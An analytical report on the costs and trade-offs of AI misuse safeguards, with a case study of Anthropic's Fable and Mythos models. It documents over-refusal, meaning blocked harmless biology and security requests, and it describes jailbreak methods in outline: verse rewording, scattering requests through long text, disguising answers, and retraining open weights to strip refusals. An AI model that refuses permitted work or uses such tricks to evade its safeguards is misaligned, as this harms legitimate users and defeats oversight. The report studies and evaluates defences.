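# The costs of AI misuse safeguards in money, performance, openness, research access and privacy

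## What misuse safeguards are and what they cost

Misuse safeguards are measures that artificial intelligence developers take to stop people from using a model to cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack on a hospital or the making of a biological weapon. Developers apply some safeguards during training, when they decide what a model learns. They apply others while people use the model, such as a filter that screens users' questions or an identity check before users get access. All of these safeguards have drawbacks. The filter uses computing power and sometimes blocks an ordinary question from a nurse or a programmer. The identity check keeps out some people who have good reason to use the model.

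NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines from the US standards agency, defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm. The risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. This definition excludes accidents, such as wrong medical advice to a patient who asked in good faith. The guidelines count only marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what existed before it. Marginal risk can be smaller than it first appears because most serious attacks take several steps, and a model may help with only some of them. For example, someone with perfect written instructions for a weapon still needs materials and a laboratory.

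### Dual use and uplift

Misuse safeguards have drawbacks largely because harmful requests often look like ordinary work. Developers call knowledge or a request dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. A question about growing that pathogen could come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone who means to release it, and the wording might be identical. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, including Fable 5, gives this example. It also mentions captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

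The standard example in cybersecurity is scanning a company's code for vulnerabilities, which its security team does to fix them and an attacker does to break in. Anthropic writes that for the riskier kinds of security work, the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The text of a request seldom shows either one.

Uplift is the extra ability a model gives someone beyond what other available tools would give. It depends on the date as much as on the model. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that could have found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have given an attacker a great deal of uplift, but finding it today gives none because every scanner already detects it. For the same reason, a safeguard that blocks information found in any textbook frustrates the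 person asking but removes almost no danger.

### The layers of defence

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, has listed the safeguards its members use or are considering against biological misuse. Developers use many of the same safeguards in cybersecurity.

The earliest safeguard is filtering the training data. Before training, a developer can use keyword searches or automated classifiers to remove documents such as protocols for engineering pathogens, so that the model never learns what an attacker would ask it for. But the papers that would help someone modify a dangerous virus also help a model reason about vaccines. A model may also still infer the removed information from the harmless material that remains.

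In refusal training, which comes next, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, including refusals to explain how to make a weapon, and then rewards it for the answers that human or AI reviewers prefer. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves its knowledge in place, which is why jailbreaks work. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) cites researchers who got a variety of models to comply by turning the forbidden question into verse. Some jailbreaks work only in a narrow setting, while a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests, as if the safeguards were absent. Developers look for both kinds by red-teaming, or testing safeguards by trying to defeat them.

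Because models trained to refuse harmful requests still answer some of them, developers add safety classifiers. These are smaller systems, separate from the main model, that scan requests and answers and flag those that appear dangerous. A safeguard can flag a harmless request, which is a false positive, or miss a harmful one, which is a false negative. Developers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For example, they may block a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, to miss fewer of the harmful requests that closely resemble them.

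Once a request is flagged, the system can refuse it. It can also add instructions that steer the model towards a safer answer, a method that Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes for suspected spam and malware. A third option is a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. The Forum lists an experimental option in which the system slows down its answers, or makes them worse, without telling the user.

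Classifiers process text but can't reliably identify who sent it. Vetting provides some of that information. In a trusted access programme, a developer checks a person or organisation and then gives them a model with fewer safeguards, so the other safeguards that apply to a request depend partly on the user's status.

Monitoring over time is meant to catch misuse that no single exchange reveals. An attacker can split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions and spread them over several accounts. To find such patterns, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries account by account. This requires records, which are hard to reconcile with zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's contractual promise to keep no prompts or answers after processing a request. One reason to want records anyway, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards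 with our customers* (2026), is that some attackers use stolen customer credentials, which are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

Most of these layers depend on the model running on computers the developer controls. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download, run and alter. Whoever runs it can leave the classifiers out. They can also retrain it to undo its refusals, which Rescorla says causes only minimal loss of ability in current models. Nobody can recall copies that have been downloaded. Rescorla concludes that well-funded attackers will have a capable model whatever the makers of closed models do, though it will lag somewhat behind the best models and the attackers will have to supply their own hardware.

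### Why developers stack them

NIST describes safeguards as often brittle, and no developer relies on one alone. The Forum argues for layers because several imperfect barriers protect well if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three layers each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one attack in a thousand gets through all three. If the same trick defeats every layer, one in ten still gets through, and the second and third layers add no protection.

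Real systems presumably fall somewhere between. There is some reason to doubt that their safeguards are fully independent, since Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, and a disguised request that gets past one language model may well get past a related one. Vetting and account-level monitoring use different evidence, so they complement a classifier better than a second classifier would.

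Errors against harmless users also add up across layers. If three layers each wrongly stop 2% of harmless requests, and their errors are again independent, together they stop nearly 6%. Adding a layer for safety therefore blocks more harmless requests, even when each layer looks accurate by itself.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

One pair of products makes it unusually easy to see what users lose to safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and their system card describes them as "two configurations" of a single new model (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone could use Fable, but when its classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos had some of those safeguards lifted and went only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic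 releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for making a model this capable public. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that they are also one model, with Fable open to everyone and Mythos open to organisations that apply and pass vetting. Fable 5.2 normally sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5.

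### The costs and who bears them

NIST warns that some safeguards involve trade-offs in cost, transparency, researcher access and user privacy. The Forum adds performance. Each safeguard involves a different mix of these trade-offs. Keeping a model closed is also a safeguard, because it makes the outer layers of safeguards enforceable.

| Safeguard | What it costs | Kind of cost | Who bears most of it |
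|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The model loses useful science along with the dangerous parts | Performance | Specialists, above all biologists |
| Refusal training | The model turns down some harmless requests; experts must write and test examples | Performance, staff | Ordinary users, developer |
| Safety classifiers | A second system reads each exchange, delays the answer and flags some harmless requests | Computing, performance | Developer, ordinary users, specialists |
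| Response to a flag | The user gets a weaker answer or none; a hidden slowdown can mislead honest users | Performance, transparency | Specialists |
| Vetting of users | Applicants fill in forms and prove who they are; some legitimate users cannot or will not | Research access, privacy, staff | Specialists, independent researchers |
| Monitoring over time | The provider stores conversations, and people review some of them | Privacy, staff, computing | Users, business customers, developer |
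| Keeping weights and safeguard details private | Outsiders cannot alter the model or fully check the developer's claims | Openness, research access | Independent researchers, the public |

The developer is the first to pay for safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards team includes specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, and its classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Customers pay no separate charge for this. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same list price, $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, so Anthropic either absorbs the expense of Fable's extra checks or spreads it across all its customers. Businesses that build their own software on Fable also bear a smaller expense directly, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* tells them to configure the fallback themselves.

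Ordinary users usually lose little performance. At the June launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. The 95% figure comes from the company's own early data and is an average over all users, including those who never mention pathogens. At that time, Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a virologist would have been using the weaker model for much of the working day.

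Benchmarks can hide the same concentration. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes this small gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. But most of the safeguards' blocking occurs in hacking and protein design, and the page gives scores on those tests only for Mythos 5.2, so readers cannot work out the loss there from the published table.

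Safeguards reduce performance most for specialists. In August 2026, after a change that let through many more everyday health questions, Anthropic wrote that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. The following month, Anthropic gave security teams some help by letting Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write the exploits that would take advantage of them. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, routinely need exploits. They can avoid the worse answers by applying for vetted access, but they have to wait for it.

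The public receives the main benefit of safeguards, a lower chance of a catastrophic attack, but it also bears harms that are hard to trace to any one decision. A treatment may arrive later because a laboratory worked with a weaker model, or a security flaw may stay unfixed because a defender's request was refused for looking like an attacker's. The public also bears the harm from any misuse that safeguards miss.

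How much users seem to lose from safeguards depends on the comparison. Compared with having Fable without safeguards, biologists lost a great deal in June 2026. But Anthropic says the alternative to a very broad biology block was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Compared with that delay, biologists lost little, and users in other fields gained early access. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the judgement that releasing the model without strong biology safeguards was not an option, which rests on Anthropic's own assessment of how much uplift the model could give.

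## Where to set the line between allowed and blocked requests

A safety classifier gives each request a score rather than labeling it safe or dangerous, so every developer that uses one has to choose the score at which blocking starts. Anthropic made an extreme choice in June 2026, when it blocked nearly all biology requests.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for requests that look more dangerous, and the developer blocks everything above 0.8. A harmful request that scores 0.7, perhaps because an attacker worded it carefully, gets through. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 stops that request, but it also stops every harmless request that scores between 0.6 and 0.8. The change produces fewer false negatives and more false positives without affecting how well the classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones. As long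 as some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 essay from the AI security company Irregular, concludes that developers should weigh the two risks against each other explicitly.

Decision theory offers a simple way to do this. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, B the cost of blocking a harmless request, and H the harm that follows from answering a harmful one. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)B. Answering is a mistake only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is pH. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

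pH > (1 − p)B,

which rearranges to

p > B / (B + H).

If allowing a harmful request is as bad as blocking an innocent one, the developer should block any request that is more likely than not to be harmful. If allowing a harmful request is 999 times as bad, the developer should block any request with more than a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful, which includes a request that is 99.8% likely to be innocent.

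B depends on what the user gets in place of the blocked answer. If a weaker model answers the flagged request, B is only the difference between the two answers. H counts only the harm that uplift makes possible, so it is close to zero for textbook knowledge. Irregular similarly argues that developers gain little by restricting cybersecurity techniques up to roughly undergraduate level, because these are easy to find elsewhere. Expert techniques, by contrast, are in its view harder to find and interest fewer people, most of whom work for organisations that can prove who they are.

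The classifier's score can overstate p, the probability that a request is harmful. Developers usually train classifiers on data in which harmful examples are common, but harmful requests are very rare in live traffic. A request that scores 0.9 may therefore be far less than 90% likely to be harmful.

### Rare harm and many false alarms

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that ten of 10 million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches nine of them and wrongly flags only 0.05% of the rest. The developer then blocks about 5,000 harmless requests to stop nine harmful ones, and a flagged request has less than a one in 500 chance of being harmful.

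Whether 556 wrong blocks per catch is too many depends on H. The classifier is worth running if a miss is more than 556 times as bad as a wrong block. Suppose a stricter threshold would also catch the tenth harmful request, but would flag 1% of harmless requests, or about 100,000. Since the lenient threshold already catches the other nine, the tenth catch adds about 95,000 wrong blocks. The developer should judge the stricter threshold by that number rather than by its average of 10,000 wrong blocks per catch. So the developer should use no classifier if a miss is less than 556 times as bad as a wrong block, the lenient threshold if it is between 556 and 95,000 times as bad, and the strict one if it is more than 95,000 times as bad.

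Suppose a wrong block costs $1, for about a minute of somebody's time, and an attack would do $10 billion of damage. H is that damage multiplied by the chance that a single answer makes the difference between an attack and no attack. If the chance is one in 100 million, H is $100 and the developer should leave the classifier off. At one in 10 million, H is $1,000 and the lenient threshold is best. At one in 10,000, H is $1 million and the strict threshold is by far the best.

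Nobody can measure that chance. There is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate it, and laboratory tests of a model measure what it can explain or design, not how many people would try to use it for an attack or how many would succeed. Two people could therefore agree about every property of the classifier and still disagree about where to set its threshold.

B is also hard to estimate. A student whose request is wrongly blocked loses a minute, while a vaccine laboratory that has to use a weaker model for months may lose far more, so a single threshold will be wrong for many users. Irregular therefore recommends that developers use information beyond the request itself, such as the user's history. The date can also matter, since a script that exploits a flaw published yesterday is more dangerous than one for a flaw that most organisations patched years ago. Unlike moving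 the threshold, using such information can reduce both kinds of error at once, because it changes the estimate of p or H for the particular request.

Low error rates also add up over long sessions. A coding agent might go through 100 exchanges on one task. If each exchange has an independent 0.05% chance of a wrong flag, nearly 5% of such sessions will contain at least one wrong flag. Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% of sessions with a fallback includes both right and wrong flags, and it does not show how often the classifiers flagged individual exchanges.

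### Why developers block requests they think are harmless

The threshold rule applies to each request as written, but attackers can reword a request until its score falls. A plain request for an exploit might score 0.9, and a clever disguise might lower that to 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 would let the disguised request through. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would block it, but would also block harmless requests that score between 0.3 and 0.6.

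This is the main argument for a safety margin, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave its cyber classifiers a much larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin also helps when a jailbreak succeeds. Many jailbreaks shift the line only slightly, so the attacker gets material from inside the margin, which was probably harmless anyway. In Anthropic's view, all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June were of this minor kind. That is the company's assessment of its own product, but the reasoning is sound as long as the material in the margin is in fact low-risk.

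A more capable model needs a wider safety margin because a harmful request that gets through does more harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, gives this as the reason Fable's cyber safeguards still trigger more readily than those of the less capable Claude Opus 5. The same request can therefore be blocked on one model and allowed on another without inconsistency.

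### Three ways to block less

A developer that announces a fall in blocked requests may have done one of three quite different things, or a mixture of them.

It may have raised the threshold. More harmless requests then get through, and so do more harmful ones.

A fall in blocked requests may reflect a change in what the developer forbids rather than a more accurate classifier. Imagine a classifier that blocks 100 requests a day, of which 40 ask it to scan source code for flaws, 40 are ordinary debugging and 20 ask for exploits. If the developer decides to allow scanning, blocks fall by 40%, but the classifier still mistakes debugging for hacking just as often. A scan that helps an attacker no longer counts as a miss, because scanning is now allowed. The new rule may be wiser than the old one, but the fall in blocks isn't evidence that it is.

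The developer may instead have built a classifier that better separates harmless requests from harmful ones, so their scores overlap less. Only this change can reduce wrong blocks without letting through anything the developer would rather stop.

A percentage alone is consistent with all three. To tell them apart, one needs to know what happened to the misses, measured against a fixed definition of harm.

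### Biology on Fable

Outside testing gives the most concrete picture of what Fable 5 blocked at launch. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned test from June 2026, took 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120:

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
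| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

Opus 4.8, the control, answered every question. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how many phases a mixture of three components can have at equilibrium.

The sample is small, and Fable blocked only four more questions in high-school biology than in virology, a gap that could be chance. The high-school biology result is more reliable, because Fable blocked all 15 questions, which would happen less than one time in 25 if the true blocking rate were below 80%. These are also published exam questions, so an attacker gains nothing from the answers and H is practically zero. Under the threshold rule, a classifier that could recognise such questions should never block them.

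Safeguards also blocked many harder questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, ranking second. Counting refusals as failures lowered its score to 55.56% and its rank to 94th. The drop means the safeguards blocked about two in five questions.

Users quickly noticed the over-blocking. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports complaints from customers and researchers, including the research scientist Mike Famulare, that Fable could flag a harmless prompt on the first turn of a conversation. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* adds that some sessions stopped mid-task and that the over-blocking became a running joke. These anecdotes fit the measurements, although people who get their answer rarely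 write about it.

Anthropic's reply, that the alternative was a delay of weeks or months, makes some sense under the threshold rule. A classifier that cannot tell coursework from weapons work in effect assigns the same p to all of biology, so the developer has to either allow or block the whole subject. If H is large enough, blocking it is right even though nearly all the blocked requests are harmless.

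The reply does not explain why the classifier had to be so crude. Telling a question about giraffes from one about pathogen design does not look hard. The best explanation is probably that attackers can imitate students, so they might exploit any exception made for harmless biology. Anthropic says that its classifiers need to withstand deliberate attempts to get past them, which takes additional research and testing. That is a fair point about borderline requests, but it is less convincing for elementary ones, where the answer is of no use to an attacker.

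In August, two months after the launch, Anthropic loosened the biology rules. The classifier learns from a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content to allow or block. Anthropic revised these rules to specify in detail which benign uses to allow, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, fallbacks to the weaker model on biology requests dropped by about 85% across its products. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now mostly reach Fable. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledges that some very low-risk requests do too, as a safety margin.

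Anthropic says the 85% came partly from a classifier that is better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, and partly from moving the boundary so that much of the old margin is now allowed. It does not say how much each change contributed.

The meaning of the 85% figure also changed. In August it covered all biology-related fallbacks. When Anthropic introduced Fable 5.1 in September, it said the same update made the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both could be roughly true if most of the fallbacks came from students and patients. But a virologist reading the August figure might expect 85% fewer interruptions, and could easily see almost no change.

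### Cybersecurity on Fable

In cybersecurity, the complaints came from people doing defensive work. According to an article carried by longform.social, Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 automatically rerouted his routine tasks in incident response, detection and basic forensics, all of which defenders do during or after an attack.

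By contrast, Fable blocked none of the computer security questions in the MMLU test, probably because its questions are about what something means, while Lee was asking the model to do the work. Anthropic says it weighted the training data for its cyber classifiers towards long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these make widespread abuse possible. If this explanation is right, a test made of exam questions would miss most of the false positives that security professionals encounter.

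The problem eventually shrank, but it first grew when Anthropic added a classifier at the end of June, following a dispute with the US government. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging.

Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 to intervene around 60% less often per session than the previous safeguards on Fable 5. If "previous" means the stricter classifier of the summer, part of this drop reversed the earlier rise. Another part came from the decision to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Opus 5 was already allowed to do. The permission doesn't cover compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software reaches its users.

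Anthropic defends this line by considering whether attackers or defenders gain more from each skill. Defenders usually have their own source code. Someone who searches a binary often lacks the source, and is more likely to be attacking somebody else's program. This rule of thumb has obvious exceptions, since anyone can read open-source code and some researchers have innocent reasons to examine binaries.

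The test results support the line better. In a test that asks models to find and exploit flaws in open-source projects, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, made some progress in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%, so the two were about equal at finding flaws. But Mythos 5.1 achieved the most serious kind of exploit on 17 targets, and Opus 5 on only 4. In a separate test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes into full working exploits in 245 of 250 trials, and Opus 5 in 131. Opus 5 was already available for scanning source code, so letting Fable scan it too added little to what an attacker could achieve, while letting Fable write exploits would have added a lot. In terms of the threshold rule, H was small for finding flaws and large for exploiting them, and Anthropic drew the line between the two.

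The announcement is less precise about its headline number. Anthropic describes it as 60% fewer interventions in one place and 60% fewer false positives in another, but these are different quantities. When Fable 5 blocked a request to scan source code, it was correctly following the rule at the time. Allowing such requests reduces interventions, but it reduces false positives only if one judges the old blocks by the new rule.

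Some of the improvement does seem to come from telling harmful and harmless requests apart more accurately. To test this, Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive, such as patching known flaws or responding to an incident. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 had, though still more than Opus 5. This test is more informative than a count of blocks because every model is compared on the same harmless sessions. However, the language model that sorted the sessions might mistake a disguised attack for defensive work, just as the classifier might.

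The safeguards still lowered performance on ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents on coding tasks. Apart from random variation, the five-point gap comes from tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* predicted that Anthropic would reduce false positives while keeping its generally aggressive approach, and this is roughly what has happened. Blocks fell again with Fable 5.2, released in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the figures from Anthropic's early testing, shown here beside the earlier ones.

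| Change, 2026 | Reported fall | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| August: new biology rules for Fable 5 | About 85% | Biology fallbacks across Anthropic's products |
| September: Fable 5.1 | About 60% | Cyber interventions per Claude Code session, compared with Fable 5 |
| November: Fable 5.2 | About 55% overall; 60% in cybersecurity, 40% in biology | Blocks on claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, compared with Fable 5.1 |

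If cybersecurity and biology were the only categories in the November count, the overall figure of 55% implies that cybersecurity made up about three-quarters of the blocks under Fable 5.1. The overall figure therefore mostly reflects programmers' experience and makes biologists' results look better than they were.

Multiplying the reported falls in blocked requests together gives only an unreliable estimate, because the counts cover different products and depend on what people ask. By that estimate, Fable 5.2 blocks about a sixth as many cyber requests as Fable 5 did over the summer, and about a tenth as many biology requests as at launch. If biologists stop asking because they have learned that Fable won't help, the number of blocks falls even though nobody is better off. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research, according to Pogorelec.

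### Comparing over-refusal between models

Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests. The usual way to measure it is to collect prompts that sound dangerous but are not, and count how many a model refuses. Anthropic reports that, on tests of this kind, Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics.

That may surprise anyone who used Fable in June, but these tests measure the refusals a model learned in training. Mythos 5.1 was tested without the additional classifiers that guard Fable 5.1, and those classifiers cause most of the over-refusal. A model can therefore score very well on over-refusal while the product built on it blocks legitimate requests, such as questions from a biology class.

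Comparisons between developers therefore have to test whole products, and the evidence of this kind is thin. One example is Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports an overall pass rate of 22.0% for Fable 5 and 24.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the tasks that Fable answered itself it passed 22.8%, and on those that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8 the rate was 17.6%. Those numbers imply that the safeguards diverted around 15% of tasks. They also imply that the safeguards were not the main reason why Fable came second. Had it done as well on the diverted tasks as on the others, it would have passed 22.8% overall, still short of GPT-5.5. (The diverted tasks may of course have been harder or easier than the rest.)

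None of this shows how often GPT-5.5 refuses harmless requests. A proper comparison would send the same harmless requests, including both tasks and factual questions, to each company's product in the same week. The results would quickly go out of date. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* points out that a developer can retune a classifier on its own servers without changing the model, so any measured rate applies only to the configuration tested.

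### What the looser rules let through

All the figures so far concern requests that developers block. Public evidence is much weaker on the other side of the tradeoff, the harmful requests that models now answer.

When Anthropic loosened its rules for biology, it gave no miss rate for the new classifier. It says it verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. "Generally" could mean 99.9% of the time or 90%, and for a weapon that could kill large numbers of people, that difference matters much more than whether fallbacks fell by 85% or 75%.

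For cybersecurity, Anthropic measured recall, the share of harmful examples that a classifier flags. It reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test, meaning that they reach the top of its scale. This is evidence that the new rules did not create an obvious gap in protection. But a test on which a classifier gets the top score cannot show whether its successor is slightly worse, and a fixed set of examples doesn't adapt as an attacker would. Anthropic tests resistance to jailbreaks separately and says it has found no jailbreak of critical severity.

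The recall test also covers only what Anthropic still forbids. Anthropic now allows source-code scanning, so the test cannot count any attack that begins with a scan by Fable. The case for allowing scans was that Fable 5.1 was no better at finding flaws than a model already on sale. That may soon stop being true. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for the newer Opus 5.5, and quotes a Mozilla engineer who says that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searching for flaws in Firefox. If Fable 5.2 is allowed to do the same kind of scanning, H has risen for a task that Anthropic reclassified when H was low. Defenders also gain from better scanning, perhaps more than attackers do, but that is now a separate argument that needs its own evidence.

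Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards in general are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. Pogorelec reports this claim alongside the 55% fall in blocks but gives no miss rate. A better classifier could block fewer requests and be just as robust. A higher blocking threshold could also reduce blocks, and the safeguards could seem just as robust for a while if nobody tested requests that fall between the old and new thresholds.

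Live traffic doesn't settle the matter either. In the illustrative example, the classifier let through nearly 10 million requests, one of them harmful. A team that reviewed 100,000 of these at random would have about a 1% chance of finding the harmful one. Reviewing suspicious accounts first would improve the odds, though not by a known amount. Wrong blocks are easier to find because annoyed users usually report them. A developer that responds mainly to the errors it hears about will therefore tend to loosen its rules over time, whether or not looser rules are better.

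## The computing cost of checking every exchange

A classifier has to score every exchange wherever the developer sets the threshold, and that takes computing power. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it reads or writes, and a second model that reads the same conversation repeats much of that work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, estimates that a monitor as capable as the main model could double the cost of the service. A smaller monitor uses less computing power but tends to miss more attacks.

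Checking also takes time. If a classifier must approve the request before the main model starts, the user waits longer for the first word. If it must approve the complete answer, the user sees nothing until the last word is written. To avoid the longer wait, a developer can score the answer while it streams to the user and cut it off when the score gets too high, but the user may see some harmful text first.

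### The 2025 system

Anthropic published its first detailed cost figures in January 2025, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons with two classifiers, both built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. One read the request and the other scored the answer token by token. On an automated test, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. In simulated streaming, they stopped the answer too late in about 1.2% of attempts.

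The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of inference (running a model after training). The researchers took 1,000 real exchanges, which averaged 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output, and priced the classifiers' reading at Anthropic's public rates. About 97% of what the classifiers read was input. A service with short prompts and long answers would see a smaller percentage increase in cost, because the main model's output is priced higher per token than its input. If Anthropic's profit margins differ between the main model and the classifier model, the increase in actual computing also differs from 23.7%.

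Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals, in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. With so few extra refusals, chance matters a good deal. Treating the 19 as a simple count gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.55 points, which accounts for sampling error but not for differences between users. The rise was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

The paper's best-known result, that more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming turned up no universal jailbreak, comes from an earlier prototype, which used classifiers built from the full-sized Sonnet and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The later system, which needed less computing and refused few requests, faced only automated tests. So in early 2025 no single system had been shown to combine low computing use, a refusal rate users would tolerate and resistance to determined human attackers.

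### Reading the answer together with the request

Further testing revealed two weaknesses. Some attackers scattered a forbidden request through a long, innocent-looking text. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that checked it without the request. These tricks also make the main model less accurate. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on the GPQA Diamond science questions from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. The gap is worrying because it suggests that a better trick might reduce accuracy even less.

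Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It used about 50% more computing power than the previous pair of classifiers, because a Haiku-sized model read the answers instead of a smaller one.

The researchers paid red-teamers to attack both systems with eight questions about weapons. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, so the rate roughly halved. But with counts this small, two equally strong systems would show a gap at least that wide by chance about one time in four.

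### A small classifier in front of a large one

Most traffic falls far below the threshold, so running a large classifier on all of it wastes compute. In a cascade, a small classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a large classifier. The small classifier can be set to flag exchanges readily, because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

Let c be the cost of the small classifier as a fraction of the large one's, and e the share of traffic that it escalates. The cascade then costs c + e, relative to running the large classifier on everything. In Anthropic's cascade c was about a third and e about 10%:

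1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43

The cascade therefore costs 43% as much, a 2.3-fold saving. The small classifier accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of what remains.

Cunningham and colleagues measured a larger saving, 5.4-fold, relative to the exchange classifier, but only part of it came from the cascade. They had also moved to newer models and made the software more efficient, and the updated large classifier alone needed a third of the computing power of the old one. Dividing 5.4 by 3 leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat below the 2.3 expected from the arithmetic. Rounding in the inputs may explain the difference.

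A developer can also use the formula to find further savings. Halving the escalation rate would lower the total only from 0.43 to 0.38, while a first check that used no compute would lower it to 0.10.

### Probes

A linear probe comes close to costing nothing. As the main model processes each token, it produces activations, long lists of numbers at each of its layers, which it normally uses once and discards. The probe takes a weighted sum of those numbers and turns it into a probability:

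p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W is a list of weights learned in training, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any score z to a number between 0 and 1. The result p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, given the text so far.

The probe needs little extra computation because it reuses the main model's processing of the text. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would take about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

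A probe that judges every token separately is easily startled. One odd word can push the score up for a moment, and in a streaming system a single flag ends the answer. The researchers therefore trained the probe on the average score of the last 16 tokens:

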